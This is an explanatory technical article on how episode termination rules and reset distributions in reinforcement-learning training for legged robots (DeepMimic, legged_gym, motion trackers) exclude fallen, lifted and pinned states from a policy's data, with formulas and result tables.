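# How episode endings and resets keep falls, lifting and pinning out of legged robots' training data

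## How training episodes start, end and decide what a robot's policy sees

A legged robot walks on two legs (a humanoid) or four (a quadruped), and its control software computes what every joint should do next, dozens of times a second. Many groups now produce that software by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Because trial and error on a real robot is slow and breaks hardware, most training takes place in a physics simulator, and engineers then copy the finished controller onto the robot.

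A policy trains in short simulated episodes. In each one, the robot starts on its feet and tries to walk until it falls or runs out of time, and then the software stands it up again. This saves a lot of computing, but it gives the policy almost no experience of lying upside down, hanging from a hoist or being stuck under furniture, all of which can happen to a real robot.

### The learning loop

The policy is a neural network that learns to turn sensor readings into motor commands. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical policy for ANYmal C, a quadruped. Fifty times a second, the policy received the velocity and rotation rate of the robot's trunk, the direction of gravity, the angle and speed of each joint, its own previous commands and 108 measurements of the terrain. It returned a target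 angle for each joint.

A target angle is not yet a force. Between the policy and the motors sits a PD controller (for "proportional-derivative"), a simple loop that computes the torque τ. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, write it as

τ = −k_p (q − q̄) − k_d q̇

where q is the joint's present angle, q̄ the target, q̇ the joint's speed, and k_p and k_d are constants that an engineer picks by hand. The joint behaves as if a damped spring tied it to the target: the wider the gap, the harder the motor pulls.

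The reward in the ANYmal work was a weighted sum of nine terms. The main terms rewarded following a commanded speed and direction, while others penalized torque, jerky motion and knocks against the knees and shins. In the run that produced the policy for the real robot, 4,096 simulated copies ran in parallel. Each took 24 steps, the algorithm adjusted the policy on the resulting 98,304 samples, and the cycle repeated 1,500 times in under 20 minutes. The total was about 147 million steps, or 34 days of robot time.

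The algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), learns only from data that the current policy has just collected, then discards it. If a few copies of the robot roll onto their backs early in training, the data from those rolls is gone after the next update.

### From starting state to training data

An episode is one simulated run, from a starting state to an ending. The software draws the starting state from the reset distribution, which gives the probability of each permitted starting state. This distribution is often narrow. In *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), every episode begins in a half-sitting posture that the robot can hold without toppling, with a little noise added to the joints.

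An episode ends in a time-out if it reaches its time limit (20 seconds for Rudin and colleagues) and in early termination if a failure condition is met first. For ANYmal, that condition was any contact on the base. For the humanoid, it was a self-collision or the base dropping to less than 60 cm above the lowest foot contact. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that these rules keep the robot from exploring states it cannot recover from.

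These choices, together with the policy and the physics, fix how often each state turns up in the data. The usual name for this is the state visitation distribution, and Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, define its discounted form, which for a robot reads

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s | s_0 drawn from the reset distribution)

with the sum running over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A state s is the full physical situation, speeds included. P is the probability that a robot which began somewhere in the reset distribution, and has followed the policy since, is in state s at step t. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in the ANYmal work, makes later steps count for less. The factor (1 − γ) merely makes the weights add up to one, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ).

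In the sum's t = 0 term, P is the reset distribution, because no physics has happened yet, so only states in which an episode may begin get weight. The t = 1 term covers states one step from a start, and the t = 2 term covers states two steps away. Each distribution comes from applying the policy and the simulator's physics once to the previous one. A state in which no episode begins can therefore get weight only if some chain of possible steps leads to it from a starting state.

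Early termination cuts these chains. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats an ending as a jump into an artificial "absorbing" state, which a run never leaves and which yields no reward. If a run ends when the robot's trunk touches the ground at step 50, all of that run's probability stays in the absorbing state from then on. Whatever would physically have come next (rolling over, kicking, lying still) drops out of the sum.

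Suppose a robot with a half-trained policy falls after one second of a 20-second episode. If the episode continues, 950 of its 1,000 steps show a robot on the floor. Discounting reduces the influence of those steps, but with γ = 0.99 they still carry about 60% of the total weight, since 0.99^50 is roughly 0.6. With early termination, no steps come from after the fall, and the simulator can use the 950 steps for nineteen more one-second attempts at walking.

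PPO does not apply the γ^t weights. It samples uniformly from the batch, so a late step counts as much as an early one. Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between the weighted and unweighted distributions shrinks at least linearly as γ approaches 1. The difference does not affect the missing states, because a state with zero probability at every step has zero weight in both distributions.

Training doesn't correct the policy in states with zero weight. Agarwal and colleagues show this most clearly for a policy stored as a table, with a separate entry for every action in every state. The gradient for the entry "action a in state s" is d(s) · Q(s, a) / (1 − γ), where d(s) is the state's weight, Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after that action, and γ is the discount factor. If d(s) is zero, the gradient is zero, however good or bad the action is.

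A neural network uses the same weights for all states, unlike a table. Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploring Restart Distributions* that an update made for one state therefore alters the output in many others, and that improving accuracy in some states often reduces it elsewhere. So the policy's output for an inverted robot changes during training as a by-product of learning to walk. Starting episodes from a wider range of states helps with this, at least on a small scale. In one test environment, *Position* (2024), a paper on reinforcement-learning benchmarks, found that restarting from many different states improved the policy over a larger part of the state space.

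The convergence proofs do not guarantee good performance in states that training never visits. Wang and colleagues' proofs assume that every state has some chance of being a starting state, which is false when every reset leaves the robot standing. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the shortfall from the best policy depends on how often the best policy would visit a state in use, divided by how often the trained policy visited it in training. If a state occurs in use but never in training, this ratio is infinite and the bound places no limit on the shortfall.

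### How the critic scores a fall and a time-out

Training also involves a second network, the critic, which predicts the discounted sum of future reward from a given state. The algorithm uses these predictions to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. To train the critic itself, the algorithm moves its prediction for a state toward a target computed one step later:

y = r + γ · I · V(s′)

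Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the critic's prediction for s′. The switch I is 1 on an ordinary step and 0 when the robot falls, so only r remains after a fall.

If steady walking earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, walking forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. The target for an ordinary step is then 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, while the target for a step that ends in a fall is 1. The critic learns to assign low values to the stumbling postures that precede falls, and the policy shifts toward actions that avoid them. The 99-point loss already penalizes falling, so the reward doesn't need a separate penalty for it.

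Ending an episode when the robot falls discourages falling only if staying upright earns a positive reward overall. If the penalties for torque and jerky motion outweighed the reward for walking, the policy would score highest by falling early. Designers therefore often add a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every time step without a fall. Reda and colleagues tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, and 1 did best by a clear margin. Without a bonus, the walker tended to get stuck falling forward, and with a bonus of 5, it balanced without ever taking a step.

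Setting I to 0 assigns a value to a fall without measuring anything that happens afterwards. A robot that lies still and one that hammers its legs against the floor both count as zero, so neither the critic nor the policy has any basis for preferring one to the other.

A time-out needs different treatment. A robot that reaches the 20-second limit is usually in mid-stride and would have kept collecting reward. If I were set to 0 there, a posture worth 100 points would get a target of 1. The critic's inputs don't include the clock, so the same readings would usually be paired with a target of 100 but occasionally with 1, and the prediction would settle on an average that is wrong for both. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem and recommends keeping I = 1 at a time-out and counting the reward that would have followed.

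In their experiments, a simulated one-legged hopper trained with the remedy on episodes of only 200 steps and afterwards hopped for at least a million. In a separate experiment, they made the time limit part of the task and gave the policy the remaining time as an input. The hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended at step 300. This gains distance within the episode, but it is useless on a real robot because a fall follows.

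Distinguishing time-outs from falls mattered in practice to Rudin and colleagues because they used 24 steps per batch, so a single episode spanned about forty updates and time-outs could occur at any point. They note that a critic can predict a fall from the robot's state but not a time-out. The widely used Gym interface did not distinguish the two endings, so they modified it. Handling time-outs correctly raised total reward by roughly 10 to 20%.

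The two endings also affect the data differently. A time-out interrupts ordinary walking, but the other copies supply plenty of that, and the restart that follows adds variety, which is why Pardo and colleagues recommend time limits. Early termination after a fall removes a whole class of states from the data.

### Inverted, lifted and pinned robots

Engineers call a state outside the intended task off-nominal. For a walking robot, such states include lying upside down, hanging in the air and being pinned under an object. Ordinary training data lacks all three, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

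Gravity and a simulated robot's own motors are enough to put it on its back, and this would occasionally happen if the episode did not end during the fall. Removing the failure condition is therefore enough to let inverted states into the training data, and adding them to the reset distribution brings them in faster. Locomotion tasks typically end an episode when the base drops too low or a collision occurs, but *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) kept only a limit on joint and base speeds because its policy had to learn to fall and get up again. A get-up task's own termination rules can still leave gaps in the training data. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), every episode starts with the robot on the ground but ends early if the torso pitches beyond 135 degrees.

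A lifted robot needs something to hold it up, but the usual simulator contains only a robot, a floor and gravity. Rudin and colleagues also shoved the robot every ten seconds, but only horizontally. No sequence of actions leads from standing on that floor to hanging a meter above it, so removing every termination rule would not add any hanging states to the training data. The two Unitree humanoids that thrashed on their hoists in 2025 were in this situation.

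Starting the robot in mid-air does not reproduce being lifted either. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) starts the base anywhere between 0.2 and 1.3 meters up, so the data includes robots with their feet off the ground, but only briefly. A free drop of 0.8 meters takes about 0.4 seconds, or 20 steps at the usual 50 per second, and the base speeds up all the way down. A robot on a hoist can hang with its feet in the air and its base nearly still for minutes, which never happens in a drop.

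Simulating a rope gives a policy experience of being suspended. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HAFO* that current controllers often overlook or oversimplify the forces of interaction with the surroundings. They attached a virtual spring and damper to a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The pull increases with the distance between the pelvis and a chosen anchor position, so moving the anchor adjusts the tension. They raised the forces gradually during training and varied where and when the forces acted. The resulting policy stayed stable while suspended in simulation, and went from hanging to walking without a separate program to switch modes. Dong and colleagues describe it as the first locomotion controller to start up safely and run stably on a rope, which suggests that such training had been rare.

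A simulated robot can be pinned only if the scene contains an object that can pin it, such as a table, whatever the starting pose or ending rules. The ending rules may also have to change, because a pinned robot's trunk is usually near the floor or touching the obstacle, and the ANYmal or humanoid rules above would then end the episode almost at once. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ROOF*, changed both the scene and the rules to teach a humanoid to get out from under obstacles. They placed plates above the fallen robot in half of the simulated scenes, and in the later stages of training they switched off early endings so that practice could continue after a failed attempt.

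Domain randomization, the standard step of randomizing physical parameters, fills none of these gaps. It varies friction or mass in the states the robot already encounters, while a wider reset distribution, an added rope or an added plate expands the set of states it can encounter. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* widens the reset distribution by turning the torso and joints by up to 90 degrees at the start of an episode, and separately varies mass by 10% and friction by 15% in either direction.

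### What a network puts out in states it never met

A policy puts any list of sensor readings through the same multiplications and outputs a set of target angles, with no option to output "unknown". Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) stress in *Exactness at Inference* that neural networks in general produce outputs as fluently far from their training data as near it, because they perform the same operation. Many different settings of the weights would produce equally good walking but completely different actions when the robot is upside down. Because the reward was never computed for an upside-down robot, training did not select between them.

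In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, a common component whose output is flat below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Outside the range of the training data, the output of these networks quickly becomes a straight line that continues in the direction it had at the edge. The line is correct if the right answer is also linear and the training data covered enough directions. Otherwise, the error grows with distance from the data.

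Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that outputs instead drifted toward a constant as inputs became less familiar. This held across eight image and text datasets, and the constant was often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Exceptions included inputs built to fool the network. Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings by architecture. In their account, outputs continue along a straight line without limit in networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no internal normalization, and drift to a constant in networks with many inputs or with parts that keep the signal within bounds.

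A constant output is a fixed set of target angles, so the PD controller would hold the robot in one posture. A runaway output would put the target far from the joint's actual angle, and since torque grows with that gap, the motor would pull as hard as its limits allow. A capped output can still make the motor pull hard. The policy network of Reda and colleagues ends in a function that keeps every command between two limits, but a large enough input to that function holds the command at one of them.

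It is hard to predict which of these a given walking policy will do. It takes dozens to low hundreds of inputs, far fewer than an image has, and none of the three studies tested a robot controller. Unlike an image classifier, a policy also runs in a loop. Each command moves the joints, and the next input includes both that command and the new joint angles. A modest error can die out over repeated steps or grow into an oscillation.

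*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined learned simulators, which were networks trained to imitate the physics of ANYmal D from 10,000 rows of recorded walking that included no falls. Policies trained inside these simulators fell in all 80 test episodes under real physics equations. Because their training data contained no falls, the single-network simulators kept predicting an upright robot, and at most 0.2% of the 512 episodes they predicted for the same policies ended in a fall.

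## DeepMimic and its successors: ending an episode on ground contact or a lost reference motion

By 2018, researchers in simulated locomotion commonly ended an episode at a fall, but their papers usually mentioned this only in passing. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) pointed this out and measured the effect of such a rule. They worked in computer animation and wanted to make a simulated character reproduce a recorded movement, such as a walk or a backflip, under realistic physics. Robotics groups later adopted much of their method, including ending episodes early.

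### How DeepMimic's characters trained

The main character was a humanoid that stood 1.62 meters tall and weighed 45 kg. It had to copy a recording, called the reference motion, which lasted between half a second and five seconds and gave a target pose for every moment. Thirty times a second, the policy received the character's pose and speeds, plus a number from 0 to 1 that marked how far the recording had advanced. It returned target angles for the PD controllers at the joints. Each movement had its own policy, which typically took about 60 million samples and two days to train on an eight-core computer.

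The reward measured how closely the character resembled the recording:

r = 0.65 r_pose + 0.1 r_speed + 0.15 r_limbs + 0.1 r_center

The four terms compare joint rotations, joint speeds, hand and foot positions, and the center of mass. Each is an exponential of the negative squared error, so a perfect match scores 1 and a poor match scores close to 0. No term can be negative, so the reward needs no separate survival bonus.

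Peng and colleagues also used reference state initialization, which starts each episode at a random moment of the recording, with the character already in the matching pose and moving at the matching speed. This helps with a backflip, for example, because a policy that always starts on its feet must jump well before it can practice landing, and until it can land, jumping earns less than staying on the ground. If some episodes begin in mid-air, the policy can practice landing from the start of training.

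Some of these starts put the character upside down, so a backflip policy gets data on being inverted, but only in the air, for a fraction of a second, while spinning toward a landing. A backflip recording never shows a body resting on its back, so no episode begins in that position.

An episode ended as soon as certain body parts, such as the torso or head, touched the ground. Otherwise it ran to its time limit, which was 20 seconds for repeating movements such as walking. All reward after a fall counted as zero.

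### The case for stopping at the fall

Peng and colleagues gave two reasons for the rule, one about reward and one about data.

The character loses more by falling when it gets zero reward afterwards. With DeepMimic's discount factor of 0.95, perfect imitation forever is worth 20 points. A character on the floor can still earn some reward by moving its limbs in time with the recording, because joint rotations and speeds make up three quarters of the reward's weight. Suppose this earns 0.35 points per step, which is worth 7 points in total. A fall then loses 13 points if the episode continues, and all 20 if it ends.

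Peng and colleagues found that without early termination, training could end with a character that fell over and mimed the movement on the ground. They call this a local optimum, meaning a behavior that any small change makes worse, even though a very different behavior would be much better.

Their other reason is that failed attempts would otherwise dominate the training data. Early in training, the character falls almost at once and cannot get up. If episodes continued, most samples would show it "struggling on the ground in vain", and the network would use much of its capacity on them. Peng and colleagues compare this to class imbalance in image recognition and similar tasks, where a program trained on 95 cats for every 5 dogs learns little about dogs.

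DeepMimic used 4,096 samples for each policy update, a small enough batch for early termination to matter. A batch that size holds about seven full 20-second episodes or more than 130 attempts that end after one second.

Time on the floor can reasonably be called futile when a character is learning a backflip. The reference motion keeps advancing whatever the character does, and none of its frames shows a body getting up from the ground, so the reward gives almost no guidance on how to get up. The description applies less obviously to a robot that has to keep working after a fall.

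The penalty and the data filter can be applied separately. A simulator could stop giving reward at a fall but keep running, which would keep the penalty and still collect data from the character on the ground. It could also end the episode and credit the character with the reward it would have earned had the episode continued, as at a time-out, which would remove the data without the penalty. Peng and colleagues switched both effects on or off together, so their experiment cannot separate them.

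### What happened without early termination

They compared three versions of the training on four movements. The scores are total rewards, scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible and 1 is the highest.

| Movement | Both devices | No reference state initialization | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
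| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Removing early termination more than halved the score on the flips and the kick. On walking it made a difference of 0.006.

So walking barely needed early termination. This may be because a character copying a steady walk soon learns to stay up, leaving no falls to trigger it, while a character learning a flip keeps falling for much longer. The scores measure only the finished policies, so early termination may still have made walking faster to learn.

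The DeepMimic walker trained without early termination went through full 20-second episodes, falls included, and ended up walking about as well as the others. This counts against the idea that floor data necessarily ruins a walking policy. It does not show that an ordinary walking robot could train equally well without early termination, because the DeepMimic walker copied a recording that gave it a target pose at every step. Many robots are instead rewarded for matching a commanded speed and have to discover a gait themselves.

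Most of the figures come from a single training run, though Peng and colleagues report consistent behavior across repeated runs. A drop from 0.791 to 0.379 is too large to be due to chance, but a difference of 0.006 could easily be noise.

Every test started from a fixed pose with early termination switched off, so a character that fell kept collecting reward for imitating the motion. The 0.379 score therefore probably overstates how much of a backflip the character had learned. The 0.730 score is also misleading, because the character trained without reference state initialization never flipped and only made a small backward hop while staying upright.

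In a separate test, Peng and colleagues pushed the trained characters at the pelvis for 0.2 seconds, increasing the force until they fell. The walker withstood 240 newtons from behind and the runner 720, although neither had been pushed during training. The researchers suspect that random variation in a policy's actions during training gave it practice at regaining balance. So policies trained with early termination can learn to correct a stumble. The test ended when a character fell, so it didn't measure what the characters did on the ground.

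### Getting up as a separate movement

The same project did train characters to get up, by treating getting up as another movement to copy. One policy learned from a 3.3-second recording of a person rising from face down, and another from a 4.0-second recording that began face up. Training took 49 million and 66 million samples respectively, about as many as for a cartwheel or a jog. A ban on torso contact would end an episode at its first frame if the character started lying down, so the list of forbidden contacts has to depend on the movement.

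To combine the skills, Peng and colleagues put the two get-up policies together with six others, for flips, a cartwheel, a kick and a roll. At the start of each movement cycle, the system picked policy i with probability

p_i(s) = exp(V_i(s)/T) / Σ_j exp(V_j(s)/T)

where V_i(s) is the reward that policy's critic predicts from the current state s, and T is a constant (0.3) that sets how strongly the choice favors the highest prediction. When the character fell, this formula switched to the right get-up policy without any scripted rule. Peng and colleagues show this in a video but give no success rate.

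Using separate policies for the backflip and for getting up leaves gaps in training. The backflip's critic has to give a fallen posture a low score, although its training episodes ended at the first forbidden contact with the ground. The get-up policies start from poses in two recordings, and neither recording covers a character that has landed on its side with an arm trapped underneath.

### DiffMimic: the same devices under another learning method

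*DiffMimic* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2023) taught similar characters similar movements without reinforcement learning. Its simulator was differentiable, meaning it could calculate how a small change in any motor command would alter the motion that followed. Training adjusted the policy directly from these calculations to reduce the squared distance between the character's motion and the recording, whereas PPO has to estimate from many trials how to adjust it.

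In Ren and colleagues' method, the simulator put the character back into the recorded pose whenever it strayed too far from the recording, and the run continued. They call this Demonstration Replay. Without it, a character meant to learn a backflip bent down and propped itself on its arms.

They then tried DeepMimic's techniques in place of their own. On the backflip, training did not converge with reference state initialization alone, or when they added early termination. When they combined reference state initialization with Demonstration Replay, the backflip took 3.8 million samples, compared with 14.9 million for Demonstration Replay alone and 31.2 million for DeepMimic.

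This was one test on one movement, but it suggests that the benefit of early termination depends on the learning method. PPO learns from the total reward of an attempt, which is lower when the attempt ends early. A method that follows slopes learns from how the distance changes with a slightly different command. Because an ending is a yes-or-no event, that slope doesn't reflect that a slightly larger error would have ended the run.

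Demonstration Replay affects the training data in much the same way as early termination. The simulator returns a falling character to the recorded pose, so the policy gets almost no practice on the floor. A project that never ends episodes early can therefore still leave fallen states out of its training data.

### Ending an episode when the robot loses its reference

Later groups trained motion trackers, which follow many recordings with one policy. A fixed rule that ends an episode on ground contact works poorly for them if some of the recordings include crawling or kneeling. Many trackers therefore end an episode when the body is too far from its position in the recording.

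*SimGenHOI* (2025), a paper on humanoids handling objects, describes early termination as a standard motion-tracking technique, used to stop the policy from learning from unrealistic or undesirable states. *SimGenHOI* also ends an episode if the object is on average more than 0.5 meters out of place, or if an expected contact with it is missing for more than ten frames in a row.

Some projects still use a plain limit on tilt. In *TaskNPoint* (2026), where a humanoid learns skills such as a tennis backhand, an episode ends if the robot's anchor body tilts more than 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. This excludes lying down in any position and the later part of every fall from the training data.

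A lost-reference rule removes some safe behavior as well as falls. A robot that stands still while the figure in its reference recording walks away will soon break the rule. But a robot lying flat on its back satisfies the rule if the figure is in the same position at that moment. The choice of recordings therefore determines which postures can stay in the data.

### How far a tracker may stray: MuscleMimic's comparison

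How strict should the limit be? Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*, tested this on a simulated human body that moves by means of 416 muscles. The policy learned from 972 recordings of walking, turning and running. At every step, the software compared 17 landmarks on the body, such as the elbows and knees, with the recording:

e = (1/17) Σ ‖(p_i − p_pelvis) − (p̂_i − p̂_pelvis)‖

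Here p_i is the position of landmark i and p̂_i is its position in the recording. Subtracting the pelvis position keeps the error low for a body that moves correctly but has drifted off course. An episode ended when e passed a limit, and a separate limit applied to the distance between the pelvis and its recorded position. Both limits were normally 0.5 meters.

Li and colleagues varied the limit during training and then judged every policy by the same standard on 108 recordings not used in training. A run succeeded if it reached the end with a landmark error below 0.3 meters and the pelvis within 0.5 meters of its position in the recording.

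| Limit in training | Successful runs | Share of frames completed | Joint-angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 66% | 84% | 8.6° |
| 0.5 m | 81% | 91% | 7.9° |
| 1 m | 90% | 95% | 6.0° |
| 10 m | 90% | 95% | 6.7° |

Policies trained with looser limits performed clearly better. A second evaluation, on the GPU version of the simulator, gave the same ranking, with success rates of 68, 82, 92 and 94%. The policy trained with the strictest limits had not learned fast turns by the end of training. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of loose limits to the extra room for exploration.

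A limit of 10 meters is close to having no early termination, because no hand or foot can be 10 meters from its proper place relative to the pelvis. If the pelvis limit changed along with the landmark limit, a body that fell during a walk at 1.2 meters per second would stay in the data for about eight seconds before the recording had moved 10 meters ahead. With a 1-meter limit it would stay for roughly half a second, and with a 0.5-meter limit the episode would usually end before the body reached the floor. Raising the limit from 1 meter to 10 did not reduce the success rate.

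Strict limits did give higher and steadier reward for about the first 100 million of the 2 billion training steps. This fits Peng and colleagues' argument that data from the floor hinders learning mainly while a policy is still incompetent. Li and colleagues also recommend tighter limits when adapting a policy to one difficult movement, because a loose limit lets it skip the hard part. To teach a vertical jump, they tightened the pelvis limit so that the body had to leave the ground.

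These results agree with the DeepMimic table in that locomotion did well with little or no early termination, while acrobatic movements benefited from it. Li and colleagues nevertheless kept both limits at 0.5 meters for the full-body model they released, which trained for almost 16 billion steps.

Early endings can also distort an evaluation. *HIGenNTO* (2026), which generates movements for humanoids and tests how well trackers follow them, records when a termination rule would have ended a run but lets the run continue. If the run stopped there, a policy that fails early would be scored almost entirely on the easy opening of each movement. Such scoring may explain why, in Li and colleagues' results, the policy with the 0.25-meter limit had the smallest pelvis position error of the four, 6.7 centimeters, even though it completed the fewest frames.

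Success meant staying close to a recording of someone on their feet, so learning to get up after a fall would not have raised a policy's score on any of these measurements.

### Embrace Collisions: a rule that permits rolling and sitting

The usual limits on tilt and height make training impossible for some tasks. A robot that has to roll on the floor or rise from it starts in a position that would count as a failure in a walking task. Zhuang and Zhao (2025) faced this problem in *Embrace Collisions* when they trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to get up, crawl and perform a breakdance move. The Conference on Robot Learning published the work as *Embrace Contacts*.

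They dropped the limits on absolute tilt and height. The policy received a series of target poses, each with a time to reach it. The software checked the robot only at those times, and it ended the episode if the base was more than 0.5 meters from its target or if the base's rotation or the joint angles were too far off. Between targets, the robot could take any posture and touch the ground with any part of its body.

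The timing was loose because human recordings do not fit a robot's proportions, and after conversion some show a body floating above the floor or sinking into it. A rule that checked every frame would penalize the robot for failing to match physically impossible poses. The policy was also rewarded for matching the target poses only at the due times, so it was free to find its own way from one pose to the next.

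Zhuang and Zhao also drew each episode's starting pose from the first 60% of a recording, so that a policy that could not yet rise from the ground would still train on later stages of getting up.

The new rule worked only with suitable recordings. Zhuang and Zhao trained one policy on a small set that included getting up, crawling and jiu-jitsu, and it completed 94.3% of simulated get-up attempts. With the same reward settings and number of training iterations, a policy trained on all of AMASS, a large archive of human motion, completed 1.45%. Both policies completed all of the standing dances.

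Most AMASS recordings show people on their feet. A policy trained on all of them would squat but would not put its hands on the ground. Its termination rule no longer excluded lying down, but few targets required it, so the policy had little practice. Changing a termination rule makes a state possible in the data, but the starting poses and targets still determine how often it occurs.

Under this rule, if the robot slips onto its back while the next target is a standing pose, it must get back within the limits by the time that target comes due, or the episode ends. The policy therefore still learns about being on the floor mostly from planned movements, and much less from the tangled postures that follow an accidental fall.

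### Giving a fallen tracker a few seconds

Two trackers from 2026 keep the error limits but delay the end of the episode. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stubborn*, argue that ending an episode at the first large error prevents a tracker from learning to recover. In their training, a G1 humanoid exceeds the limits when its height is more than 0.25 meters from the reference motion or its orientation is more than 90 degrees off. Each step then has a 0.005 probability of ending the episode until the robot is back within the limits.

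They based the 1/200 chance of ending the episode at each step on the time a recovery takes. At 50 steps per second, a robot that stays down waits an average of 200 steps, or four seconds, before its episode ends. The chance that the episode is still running after k steps is 0.995^k, which is about 37% after four seconds and 8% after ten.

The change also softens the penalty for falling. Under the random rule, the critic's average target for a fallen robot is

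y = r + γ(1 − p)V(s′)

where p is the probability of ending (0.005), and a hard ending corresponds to p = 1. A robot on the floor keeps 99.5% of the value of whatever it may achieve next, so standing up is worth learning.

Some trackers treat early endings as a sign that a section of a recording is difficult, and start more episodes there. Delaying the ending disrupted this method, because partly random endings no longer mark the hard sections reliably. Yang and colleagues instead judged difficulty by the average tracking error, and raised the chance of starting in sections where that error was high.

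*KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), a system for martial-arts movements, uses a fixed deadline instead. Episodes set aside for recovery end once the robot has broken at least one tracking limit on each of 150 consecutive steps (three seconds). All other episodes end at the first violation.

The fixed deadline ends any recovery attempt that stays outside the limits for more than three seconds at a stretch. The random rule has no such cutoff, but it yields fewer samples the longer an attempt stays outside the limits. For comparison, the get-up recordings in DeepMimic lasted 3.3 and 4.0 seconds, and they showed people who already knew how to stand up.

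### What the rules would do with a lifted or pinned robot

All of these rules were designed for falls, and they would treat a hanging robot in different ways. A character hanging from a rope doesn't touch the ground, so DeepMimic's rule would let it hang until the time limit. Hanging is missing from DeepMimic's training data only because the simulated scene has no rope.

In a tracker with a 0.5-meter pelvis limit, adding a rope would not be enough to get lifting into the training data. If the robot hung in place while its recording walked on at 1.2 meters per second, the episode would end after about 0.4 seconds. Yang and colleagues' rule ignores horizontal distance, so a robot hanging upright less than 25 centimeters too high could stay there for the whole episode. If it hung higher, the episode would end after four seconds on average.

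If a robot ended up pinned on its back under a table, DeepMimic's rule would end the episode when the robot's torso first touched the floor, and a tilt limit like *TaskNPoint*'s would end it before that. The delayed endings would let the robot push against the table for a few seconds.

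## The standard settings in legged_gym and Isaac Lab

A robot trained to follow a commanded speed has no recorded motion to stray from, so its episodes need a different ending rule. Many projects take their rule from legged_gym, the open training code that Rudin and colleagues released with their 2021 work on ANYmal.

### Crashes, collisions and pushes

Only contact on ANYmal's base counts as a crash and ends the episode. The penalty for a collision at a knee or shank is a thousandth of the reward for perfect speed tracking in the same step. A robot that stumbles onto its knees can get up and keep walking, so the training data includes these stumbles and recoveries.

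The simulator shoves the robot every ten seconds during each 20-second episode, changing the speed of its base by up to 1 m/s both lengthwise and sideways. The shoves train the policy to recover its balance, and if the robot fails to recover, the crash rule ends the episode.

Rudin and colleagues wanted fast training. They write that they were not aiming for the most robust policy possible and hoped others would use the work as a reference. In their simulated tests, a run succeeded if the robot crossed the terrain without any contact on its base, so the tests didn't cover what happens after a fall either. On the real ANYmal, the policy's target angles went to the motors without added filtering or safety checks.

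The same setup worked on other robots with few changes. Rudin and colleagues used it with the same reward to train an older ANYmal and an ANYmal carrying an arm. The Unitree A1, a quadruped a quarter of ANYmal's weight, needed lower joint stiffness, smaller torque penalties and a new default pose. Cassie, a two-legged robot, needed an extra reward for standing on one foot.

The structure of the code also helped the rules spread. *Case Study*, a programmer's notes on legged_gym, explains that all robots share one base program and that adding a robot normally requires changing only the configuration. The new robot therefore inherits the existing termination check and reset unless the programmer replaces them.

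### One control step in code order

Rofunc, a robot-learning package, includes NVIDIA's code for a closely related ANYmal task. That code runs the same sequence as legged_gym at every control step.

The simulator first runs the physics for a fiftieth of a second, while the PD controllers drive the joints toward the policy's target angles. If a push is due, the code then overwrites the base's horizontal velocity with random values between −1 and 1 m/s, leaving its vertical speed and rotation unchanged. This can suddenly change the velocity of a robot walking forward at 1 m/s by 2 m/s.

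The termination check comes next. It marks a robot for a reset if the contact force on its base exceeds 1 newton, roughly the weight of a 100-gram object, so in practice any touch counts. A separate switch makes knee contacts end the episode as well. The check also marks every robot that has reached its time limit.

The code then computes the reward for the state the robot has just reached, even if that state is a crash. If the penalties outweigh the rewards, it raises the total to zero. It then adds a termination penalty, which applies to crashes but not to time-outs. The default weight of this penalty is zero in *legged_robot_config.py*, the settings file of LeggedGym-Ex, a later framework with the same structure. At that weight, a robot that crashes loses only the reward it would have collected afterwards.

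The code then resets the robot before computing the policy's next sensor readings, so after a crash those readings describe the new starting pose. The policy never receives readings from the moment of contact and never has to act on them. It takes its last action of the episode a fiftieth of a second earlier, while the robot is still falling.

### What a reset leaves to chance

A reset samples new joint angles and places the robot's base. The A1 values below come from MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking*, which rebuilds Rudin and colleagues' environment in another library. *Parameter Tuning Guide* describes the G1 humanoid configuration in unitree_rl_lab, Unitree's training code. The ANYmal values come from Rofunc.

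| Setting | ANYmal | A1 | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | up to 0.5 m off center in each direction | fixed | random |
| Starting tilt | none | none | none |
| Starting heading | fixed | fixed | random |
| Starting base speed | fixed | up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s on each axis | not listed |
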